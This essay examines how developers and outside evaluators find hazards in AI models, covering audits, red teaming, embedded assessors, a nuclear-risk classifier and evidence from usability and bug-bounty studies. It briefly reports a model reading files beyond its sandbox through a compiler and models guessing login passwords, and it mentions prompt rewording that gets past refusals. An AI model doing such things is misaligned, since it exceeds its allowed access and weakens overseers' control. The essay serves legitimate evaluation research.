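# Finding the hazards of AI models: multiple viewpoints and outside scrutiny

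## Two ways a developer can miss a hazard

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, including work its makers did not choose in advance. The same model may write software, explain a blood test and operate a web browser. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. Developers look for hazards before release and, to some extent, afterwards. A hazard is a property of a model, or of the way people use it, that can lead to harm.

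A developer can miss a hazard because it does not know where to look. A company with no virologist on its staff may mistake a model's answer about growing a virus for textbook biology, when a specialist would notice that it covers the one step beginners usually get wrong. A developer may also have an incentive to avoid looking, since a serious finding can delay a launch and the people who would have to search for it work for the company that wants to launch.

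Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe both failures in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. (LLMs, or large language models, are general-purpose models that produce text.) They wrote that developers may have incentives to stay unaware of problems, and that even developers who tried in earnest would be unlikely to find every important flaw, because the range of possible behaviours and uses is so large. They treated concealment separately, using the example of the tobacco companies that hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish more sharply between the limits of what a developer can understand or anticipate and the conflict of interest in judging one's own product, and add that the two reinforce each other. That seems right, because a company that has little desire to find a problem has little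 reason to hire someone who would recognise it.

The remedy for ignorance, though, is testers who know things the developer doesn't, while the remedy for a conflict of interest is reviewers who lose nothing if the findings are bad. An outsider may meet one of these requirements, both, or neither.

### What the words mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A test of the model alone can miss hazards that arise only when the developer connects it to tools.

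A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. There is also some disagreement about which hazards count, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety work with older safety engineering, asks who gets to decide. Some AI researchers consider only catastrophes, but a model that flatters its users can do psychological harm without causing a catastrophe. Even a skilled and honest team will miss such harm if it has decided that looking for it isn't part of its job.

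A vulnerability, or flaw, is narrower than a hazard. It is a specific weakness in a model or its safeguards that a tester can reproduce and report. Suppose a model contains the knowledge needed to make a poison but normally refuses to explain it. The knowledge is a hazard, and a prompt wording that reliably gets past the refusal is a vulnerability. The developer can fix that vulnerability without removing the hazard.

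Three kinds of work turn these things up. An evaluation is a test with a defined procedure and a score, for instance a set of questions about laboratory methods that the tester marks against an answer key. Red teaming, a practice with roots in the military and in computer security, means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful results in order to find weaknesses. An audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard by someone outside the company. (Bengio and colleagues use "audit" for internal checks as well.)

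Red teamers usually stop once a model produces harmful text, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and their reports rarely compare the result with what a determined person could do using an ordinary web search. A successful attack therefore shows that the output is possible, but not how much it adds to anyone's ability to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming effective in practice but notes that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities that exist, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current practice tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulation or already controversial, which means many teams could miss the same hazard if it falls outside those areas.

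An audit against a fixed standard can catch a company that didn't do what it claimed, but it is much less likely to catch a hazard that the people who wrote the standard didn't think of.

### Who does the looking

Six groups search for hazards in general-purpose models. They differ in what they know and in how much the developer can help or harm them.

| Who looks | What they know | Ties to the developer |
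|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | The system and its development, better than anyone outside | Employees of the company that wants to launch |
| Invited experts | One field in depth, such as virology or fraud; often little about models | The developer picks them and sets the task |
| Contracted evaluation groups | How to test models, usually for a few kinds of risk | Rely on the developer for access and sometimes for money |
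| Government institutes | Model testing, and in some cases weapons expertise that few others have | Public funding, but usually access by the developer's consent |
| Rival developers | How to build and test comparable models | No dependence, but a commercial interest in the result |
| Uninvited researchers | Anything from machine learning to the daily life of an ordinary user | None, and as a rule no access beyond the public product |

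Independence here is the degree to which the developer cannot reward, punish, choose or silence the reviewer, and the table does not show every difference in degree. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as the main specialised private evaluators, and say that each usually negotiates a separate confidential contract with each company. Ties can also be social. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. This is a critic's judgement, but the point holds for a small field in which many people know one another.

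Uninvited researchers have the fewest ties to the developer and the least access to its models. They still matter because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, users have often discovered what a model can do after its release, by rewording their requests or connecting it to other software. Some of this work breaks the developer's terms of use, which exposes researchers to legal trouble that invited experts do not face.

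### A short history

In the months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues say that testing before release lasted six months in all. By the time they wrote, later that year, fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments with the White House that called for outside red teaming, and the British government had set up a £100 million taskforce so that neutral parties would assess the risks of AI. The taskforce later became the UK AI Security Institute.

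Over the next two years the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing some models before their release. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. The number of testers grew, but what they could see did not grow much. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, like any customer, and that they seldom had more than a few weeks to work and often had only days. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside groups often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

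Access widened in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' step-by-step reasoning. Then OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September the heads of several companies called for embedded assessors, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work as embedded assessors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Researchers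 who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Six conditions for useful scrutiny

Giving outsiders access does not guarantee that they will find hazards. Anderljung and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditors failed to report a continuing fraud, partly because they depended on management, followed formulaic standards and were overseen by a committee that lacked expertise. From this and similar cases, Anderljung and colleagues drew six conditions for effective scrutiny, whose initials spell ASPIRE.

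- Access: reviewers need the model, related versions of it, background information and the ability to train it further.
- Searching attitude: they explore and try to break the model, because a company can prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.
- Proportionality: models that are more capable, more novel or more widely used get more scrutiny.
- Independence: the developer gives up some control over who reviews, on what pay and terms, with what access, and over what happens to the results.
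- Resources: reviewers need time, money and computing power.
- Expertise: the reviewers together cover many disciplines, languages and institutions, with real depth in fields such as biosecurity.

Outside evaluators need expertise to make up for a developer's ignorance and independence to avoid its conflict of interest. A searching attitude helps with both problems, because evaluators need imagination to look in unlikely places and some protection from retaliation to keep looking once the client is unhappy. Neither expertise nor independence helps without access and resources. The framework recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a leading model, but Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators had only days or weeks.

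ASPIRE is a reasoned checklist of six conditions, with support drawn mostly from accounting, cars and aircraft. It does not estimate how many hazards reviewers would miss if just one condition failed.

### Knowledge without independence, and the reverse

Finally, a reviewer can have expertise, independence, both or neither. People tend to confuse the two because the typical outside reviewer is supposed to have both, but recent proposals treat them separately. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for meaningful independence in one clause and for differing viewpoints and areas of expertise in another. Anthropic also lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for its evaluators.

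| | New knowledge | Little new knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Largely independent | Weapons specialists at a government institute test a model on public money | An outside group with its own funding re-runs the developer's tests, using the same prompts and scoring |
| Dependent | A biologist whom the developer picks and pays designs a test in her own field | A contractor runs the developer's existing tests when its staff are short of time |

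Most of these examples follow from the jobs that developers give to outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from an industry body whose members are leading developers, lists three. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work. In robustness testing, the outsider applies methods of its own choosing. In supplementation, the outsider lends the developer expertise or extra hands. Outsiders who only provide extra hands belong in the bottom right of the table, which shows that calling an assessment "external" guarantees little by itself.

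METR (2026) did something close to confirmation when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research. Its main task was to judge a case that Anthropic had already made. Such work can be valuable. The Frontier Model Forum observes that even simply repeating a test may expose a scoring error or a result that changes with slight changes in wording. But repeating the developer's test exactly will not reveal a hazard that the test was not designed to detect.

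Brundage and colleagues support their case for fresh perspectives by pointing to the British and American government institutes, which found safety issues before release that developers then addressed. This is good evidence that outside testing can work, but weak evidence about why. The institutes' staff differ from the developers' staff in what they know and in who pays them, and either difference could explain the result.

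Researchers could isolate the effect of knowledge by hiring testers with different backgrounds on identical terms and counting the hazards that each adds to the list. They could isolate the effect of independence by giving equally skilled reviewers the same facts, varying who chooses and pays them, and comparing what they report.

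## The argument that no single organisation can anticipate every hazard

Developers accept much of this argument themselves. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave protection against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation" as two reasons for letting outsiders assess its models. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) conceded that "no single process" could capture everything from deliberate misuse to cultural nuance. Brundage and colleagues, cited earlier, also doubt that developers can "fully understand, anticipate, and characterize" the risks of their systems. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds that outside reviewers uncover blind spots because they use a wider range of methods.

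These are assertions more than findings, and some come from interested parties, since several of Brundage's co-authors work for groups that evaluate models. None of these writers lays the reasoning out step by step either. Assembled from their various remarks, it has four premises:

1. People can give a general-purpose model an open-ended range of inputs and put it to an open-ended range of uses.
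2. Some hazards appear only after other people build on the model.
3. The staff who build a model share assumptions about it.
4. People outside the company hold some of the knowledge that it takes to recognise a hazard.

Open-ended use and later modification make it impossible for anyone, including outsiders, to foresee everything that could go wrong with a model. The argument that no single organisation can anticipate every hazard also cites the assumptions its staff share and the knowledge they lack, and the case for bringing in outsiders rests on these two reasons.

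### More behaviour than anyone can test

Nobody can count the possible prompts, but their number alone doesn't show that one organisation can't anticipate every hazard. Engineers can't test a bridge under every arrangement of traffic, but they know which loads are alike, so one test can stand in for thousands. No such shortcut exists yet for language models. A small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer, and Tlaie and Farrell point out that even developers have little insight into the workings inside the model that would explain why.

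A developer's tests can miss rare harmful behaviour. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) in September 2026, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test conversations to study the model's conduct. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, fifty thousand randomly chosen tests would have about a 5% chance of showing it, while a hundred million conversations with the public would produce about a hundred cases. Testers can improve the odds by recreating the conditions that cause the behaviour, but only if they already suspect it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes the method as inherently unable to detect behaviour too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests.

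This premise is true, and it alone shows that a developer's list of hazards will be incomplete, but it gives no reason to think that anyone else's list would be better.

### Hazards that other people create

Connecting a model to tools can create hazards that a test of the model alone would miss, and so can further training by another company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the habits of its users all keep changing. Even so, Anthropic mostly tested Claude Mythos 5.1 itself rather than products such as the Claude app.

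A developer can foresee some of the harmful ways people might modify its model by trying such modifications itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in areas such as biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. This test was limited to modifications that the staff could imagine, so it couldn't cover tools that nobody had invented yet. More testers before release wouldn't help much with that either, so somebody has to keep looking for new hazards after the model is released.

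### Shared assumptions

Brundage and colleagues base this part of the argument on research into groupthink from organisational psychology. Members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and together explain away warnings, until failure becomes "unthinkable or at least unspeakable". Brundage and colleagues cite no study of groupthink inside an AI developer.

The closest thing to direct evidence is Anthropic's statement, in its September 2026 system card, that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents its internal evaluations had missed. Anthropic describes only one in detail. A partner had put the model in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, but let it send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hid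 nothing and altered nothing outside the test.

The staff may have missed this because they all thought alike, but the whole explanation may be that the partner had built a different test, with a weakness the model could exploit. The partner's own record is also mixed, because it didn't discover that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test until it searched its older results.

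Staff can also know about some of their blind spots. Anthropic, for example, lists thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations in which several AI systems work together. Outsiders from the same small field may share the developer's assumptions, in which case hiring them changes little. This premise has the weakest support of the four, although it is plausible and the incidents are consistent with it.

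### Knowledge a company may not hold: the nuclear case

A company can fill most gaps in its knowledge by hiring experts, but hiring can't fully close the gap on nuclear weapons, because the US government classifies much of what a tester would need to know. A weapons scientist who joined an AI developer would still be obliged to keep those secrets from new colleagues.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. Since February 2024 it had relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for such work.

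The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, using a method Anthropic described in August 2025. NNSA staff first spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They used what they learned to list signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a level of security classification that allowed them to share it. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into the classifier.

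Testing the classifier was harder, since NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Neither could share real examples, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts, using samples from NNSA as a guide. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

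In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, roughly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts out of 300, and a classifier could make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts and still have an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

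That matters because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in a thousand is dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but those testers were writing what looks alarming to someone without access to classified information. Anthropic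 gave no accuracy figure for real use.

The case is strong evidence that some of the necessary knowledge sits outside the company, but weaker evidence that the company couldn't *anticipate* the hazard. Anthropic knew that a model might help somebody build a nuclear weapon, but it lacked the means to judge whether its own model could. The partnership only partly solved this problem. NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, so the company has to trust the agency, and the public has to trust both because Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

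Depending on one outside source is also risky. In February 2026, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company sought assurances from the Pentagon about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (*Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*). *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk in October. Anthropic kept some ties with the government, and its *Partnerships* page lists an expanded agreement with the federal purchasing agency that same month. But the September system card has no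 section on nuclear risk, so it is unclear whether the testing continued.

### Hiring the expertise

A rich developer could reply that it can buy any knowledge except state secrets. This is largely right, because gaps in what a developer knows often result from decisions about what to spend money on. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical weapons evaluations of its own because it had chosen to put biology first. By September 2026 it had chemists as well as biologists rating how much its model could help with a weapon. A network of physicians and a council of experts on well-being advise OpenAI.

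A company can't recruit an expert for a hazard that nobody there has thought of. It hires virologists because it already worries about viruses. A company with enough expertise to assess one model may also not have enough for the next. OpenAI observed in 2024 that as models reason better about specialised subjects, people need more knowledge to judge whether an output is dangerous.

The model itself may now be able to supply expertise that a developer's staff lack. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the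 best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, specialists noticed that several resistance genes would interfere with one another, which the model's answers had left out. Five teams are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a developer can get quite far without specialists, though it will miss the sort of detail that only a specialist would know to question.

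### Knowing the model best

Insiders' second advantage is that they see the model being made. During the training of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. An outsider who saw only the finished model might have noticed the guessing but would have struggled to find the cause. The staff then tested for the habit with tasks that did not have this fault, and all of Anthropic's models guessed at login details in every trial. The problem had probably existed for some time before the staff found it, even though they were well placed to do so.

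Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. Few organisations other than the major developers have the equipment and skill to repeat the worst-case training of gpt-oss, so OpenAI asked its outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, which suggests that internal testing and outside review complement each other.

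Knowing a model well is different from knowing the settings in which people will use it. An engineer who can trace a model's bad behaviour to a fault in training may have no idea how a teenager in distress or a customs officer will use the model. Part of the insiders' advantage also comes from their access, which a developer could share more widely if it wanted to.

### What outsiders can and cannot add

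The most damaging reply is that outsiders can't list every hazard either. This is true, as shown by the partner that overlooked its own sandbox problem in an earlier model. Brundage and colleagues accept this for auditors, suggesting that a firm without enough expertise should bring in subcontractors or join with other firms. A developer could then argue that, if no one can list every hazard, it would do better to spend its money on more internal tests, monitoring after release or limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

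That argument shows that no one can promise outside review will find every hazard. Whether outside review is also a poor use of money depends on how many new hazards each additional reviewer finds compared with another employee or an automated test, and reasoning alone cannot establish that number.

The argument still supports a more modest claim, that people whose knowledge or methods differ from the developer's can find hazards it would have missed. For nuclear weapons, the developer cannot lawfully search for all the hazards alone. Adding such people increases coverage, the share of existing hazards that somebody finds, as long as they don't all miss the same things. Coverage may never reach 100%, and the number of hazards keeps growing as other people build on the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding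 to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

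## How much each added reviewer finds

An added reviewer helps only by finding hazards that nobody else has found, so their value depends on how many hazards they find and how many of those are already on the list. Researchers have measured both in studies of software usability, meaning how easily people can use a program. The stakes are lower there, but the task is similar, because several people search the same product for an unknown number of problems and then combine their lists.

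### A formula for coverage

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, showed that a short formula describes how such a list grows. Suppose a product has N problems, and p is the probability that one reviewer finds any particular problem. That reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers search separately, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all N problems gives:

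Expected number found = N[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

This holds only if the reviewers are statistically independent, meaning that one reviewer's failure to find a problem doesn't change the chance that the next will find it. This is different from being independent of the developer, since employees could meet this condition and unpaid outsiders could all miss the same problem.

Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to data from eleven usability studies. In five of them, experimenters watched people use a program, and in the other six, evaluators judged an interface against established design principles. The fitted values averaged 41 problems and a probability p of 0.31. With those values, one reviewer finds about 13 problems and five find about 35, while the fifteenth adds less than a tenth of a problem. The curve matched most of the data closely, though p ranged from 0.12 for a large office package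 to 0.58 for experts inspecting a telephone banking system.

They also calculated how many evaluators to hire. If each evaluator costs $600 and each problem found is worth $15,000, the sixteenth evaluator is the last whose findings are worth the cost. For a very large project, they doubled the costs and valued each problem at $200,000, but the number rose only to twenty-one because the formula implies that the first fifteen or twenty people find nearly everything. That would be good news for AI developers, but it depends on using a single average probability of being found for every problem.

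### Reviewers with the same gaps

Take an invented model with 40 hazards, of which 20 concern biology and 20 concern fraud. A biologist finds each biology hazard with probability 0.5 and each fraud hazard with probability 0.02. For a fraud specialist the two figures are the other way round. The formula now has to run separately for each class:

- Five biologists: 20(1 − 0.5⁵) + 20(1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 19.4 + 1.9 ≈ 21
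- Three biologists and two fraud specialists: 20(1 − 0.5³ × 0.98²) + 20(1 − 0.98³ × 0.5²) ≈ 17.6 + 15.3 ≈ 33

Everyone on both teams is equally able, since each person working alone would find 10.4 hazards on average. With the average probability of 0.26, the simple formula predicts about 31 hazards for either team, which is ten too many for the five biologists.

A sixth biologist would add 0.7 of a hazard on average to what the first five find, whereas a fraud specialist would add about nine. Even a fraud specialist who recognised only 4% of the fraud hazards would add about as much as an excellent sixth biologist. A different specialty helps this much only if the neglected area contains hazards, which a developer can't be sure of beforehand. If this model had no fraud hazards, the fraud specialist would add almost nothing.

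### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of hazards. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, half of which the first team also found. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first team probably found half of those too, which makes 60 in all (30 × 24 ÷ 12). The two teams have found 42 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 18 that neither has found.

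Correlated blind spots make this estimate too low. When two teams miss the same hazards, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and under this method a large overlap implies that few hazards remain. Two biologists from the invented example would each find about 10 hazards, with 5 in common, which gives an estimate of 22 in total. They would believe that about 6 hazards remained to be found, when there were actually 24.

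The estimate can also be too high. A biologist and a fraud specialist would, on average, find fewer than one hazard in common, and the same arithmetic would give about 270 hazards instead of 40. A small overlap can mean that many hazards remain to be found, or just that the two people looked in different places.

The same problem occurs in real data. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four researchers separately review 16 videos of people looking for a flight on an airline's website. Together they found 38 problems. Two of the researchers found 14 and 17 problems, with 10 in common. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 24 from those two lists, which would leave three to find, but the other two researchers found 17 more. Four of the six possible pairs of researchers give an estimate below the 38 problems the group found.

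In another example, three groups inspected Nielsen and Landauer's banking system: 31 people with no usability training, 19 usability specialists, and 14 experts in both usability and that kind of interface. Nielsen (1992) reported in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* that the specialists did better than the untrained group, and the double experts did better still. The interface had 16 known problems. The formula gives a total of 16 when fitted to either expert group's results, but 12 when fitted to the untrained group's. Adding more untrained people would have made that group more confident in the wrong total.

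Adding reviewers reduces random error in the estimated total number of problems. Across Nielsen and Landauer's data, the estimates varied by about 21% with four reviewers and 9% with six. Adding reviewers doesn't correct for problems they all tend to miss, so a developer whose testers come from one field should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### How much usability reviewers overlap

In 1998 the usability specialist Rolf Molich began a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations, in which teams independently assess the same product. In the first, four teams examined a calendar program and reported 162 problems. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports that only one of these problems appeared in all four teams' reports. In the fourth evaluation, 17 teams reported 340 problems with a hotel's website. According to the web-design magazine A List Apart, 205 of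 these appeared in only one team's report, and just nine appeared in more than half of the reports. Sixty-one of the 340 problems were serious or critical, and the hotel would have needed all 17 teams to learn of every one.

Molich let most of these teams choose their own tasks, methods and test users, so they were partly looking at different things. Other researchers ruled out that explanation by showing every evaluator the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they detected, only 20% were detected by all four, and 46% were detected by just one evaluator. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals and recordings of five users. Nine professionals watched moderated sessions, and each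 reported on average a third of the problems the nine reported together. For problems that at least one of them considered serious or critical, the share rose to half. The ten who watched unmoderated sessions did slightly worse.

To compare studies of different sizes, researchers use any-two agreement. They divide the number of problems both reviewers in a pair found by the total number the pair found, then average over all pairs. The two teams with 30 and 24 hazards would score 12 ÷ 42, or 29%, which is realistic. *The evaluator effect* (2003), by Hertzum and Jacobsen, reviewed eleven studies and found averages from 5% to 65%, with substantial disagreement even among experienced evaluators and about severe problems. Sauro later collected 33 results, with a median of 27%. For studies where everyone watched the same users, Sauro first put average agreement at 59%, but he and his colleagues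 lowered it to 48% after adding Molich's later data.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a problem. In the airline study, the four researchers first made 119 entries. The team then merged duplicates and removed 23 suggestions and other remarks that weren't problems, which left 38. Any-two agreement was 41%, but would have been about 36% with those remarks left in. Red teams face the same difficulty, since two prompts that produce the same dangerous recipe could count as one hazard or two. Reviewers also disagree about how important a problem is. Hertzum and colleagues found that for at least a quarter of the problems reported by several people, one person rated the problem critical and another rated it minor.

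Sauro and colleagues' counts also show that the number of problems a reviewer finds alone is a poor guide to how many that reviewer adds. The most experienced of their four researchers found 26 problems. A colleague who found 17 would have added four to that list. Another found only 14, the fewest of the four, but would have added six, the second-largest addition among the three colleagues.

None of these studies separates lasting differences in knowledge from luck and wandering attention. An evaluator who watched the same videos again a month later would probably produce a somewhat different list. This matters to a developer because more reviewers of the same kind can make up for lapses of attention, but missing knowledge requires a different kind of reviewer.

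### Evidence from bug bounties

Software companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of valid reports rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers received about 2.1 times as many reports. Each person found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues concluded that each new researcher brings a unique combination of skills and mindset, and they advised companies to recruit newcomers instead of trying to keep those who had already done well.

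This result looks far better than the coverage formula predicts, since under that formula each new person adds less than the one before. However, Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes with one another, and software with many flaws may attract many researchers. Their data also came from records of rewards, which leave out people who searched and found nothing new. If everyone in the count has found at least one flaw that nobody else had, the total will keep rising with the number of people. The result is consistent with different people finding different flaws, but it doesn't measure how much their findings overlap.

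*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured how often different people find the same security flaw. It drew on about 25,000 reports of flaws in Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, and 6,000 in Firefox. In the versions that ordinary people use, more than one person independently reported about 9% of the flaws in each browser. This understates how much people's abilities overlap, because nobody else can find a flaw once it is repaired, and a fifth were repaired within five days. Second reports tended to come soon after the first, though a few came much later. Atefi and colleagues took this to mean that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

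The most useful result for AI developers is that insiders and outsiders found different types of flaw. In Chromium, the most common type in Google's internal reports, about a third of the total, was a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory. Outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already given up. The two groups' reports also differed significantly in which parts of the browser they concerned and how severe the flaws were, and the same was true of Firefox. Insiders and outsiders have different tools and reasons for looking, so differences in knowledge may not explain all of this, but it is good evidence that outsiders do more than repeat the company's work.

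The flaws outsiders reported didn't match the ones attackers used, though. All 37 Chromium flaws that Atefi and colleagues could link to real attacks affected the public versions, while 79% of outside reports were about flaws in those versions. Thirty-seven is a small number, but a crowd can evidently find many new flaws without concentrating on the ones most likely to do harm.

### Whether diversity beats ability

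People who argue for varied teams often cite a mathematical theorem. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined a population of problem solvers looking for the best of many possible solutions. Each starts from some solution and improves it until their own method can do no more, and then the next one takes over from there. The theorem assumes the following:

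- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Nobody working alone reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the population can improve it.
- One problem solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page then drew problem solvers at random from this population, and the same type could be drawn more than once. They proved that, with probability one, for some group sizes a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random pool. A large enough random group contains every type, so somebody can always make the next improvement. But in a large enough pool, the best performers are all copies of the single best problem solver, so they all get stuck at the same point.

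Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which simple search programs looked for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each checking three fixed distances ahead. Ten programs chosen at random from 6,840 reached an average of 96.1 out of 100, while the ten best reached 93.5. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". The programs differed little in ability, though. In a representative run with a smaller set of programs, the best one scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

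In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is in the third assumption. As Hong and Page wrote it formally, someone can always move to a different solution, but that solution might be no better unless all solutions have different values. To show that the corrected theorem was trivial, Thompson imagined choosing among six problem solvers by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. After 10,000 throws, the best fifty will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top performer. The theorem then shows only that six different problem solvers do better than one, and employers can't hire identical copies of a person.

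Thompson also reran the simulation. The most diverse groups possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical objections "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and attributes the dispute to unclear measures of diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers further counterexamples and a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions the paper considers more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes an attempt to replicate the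 simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

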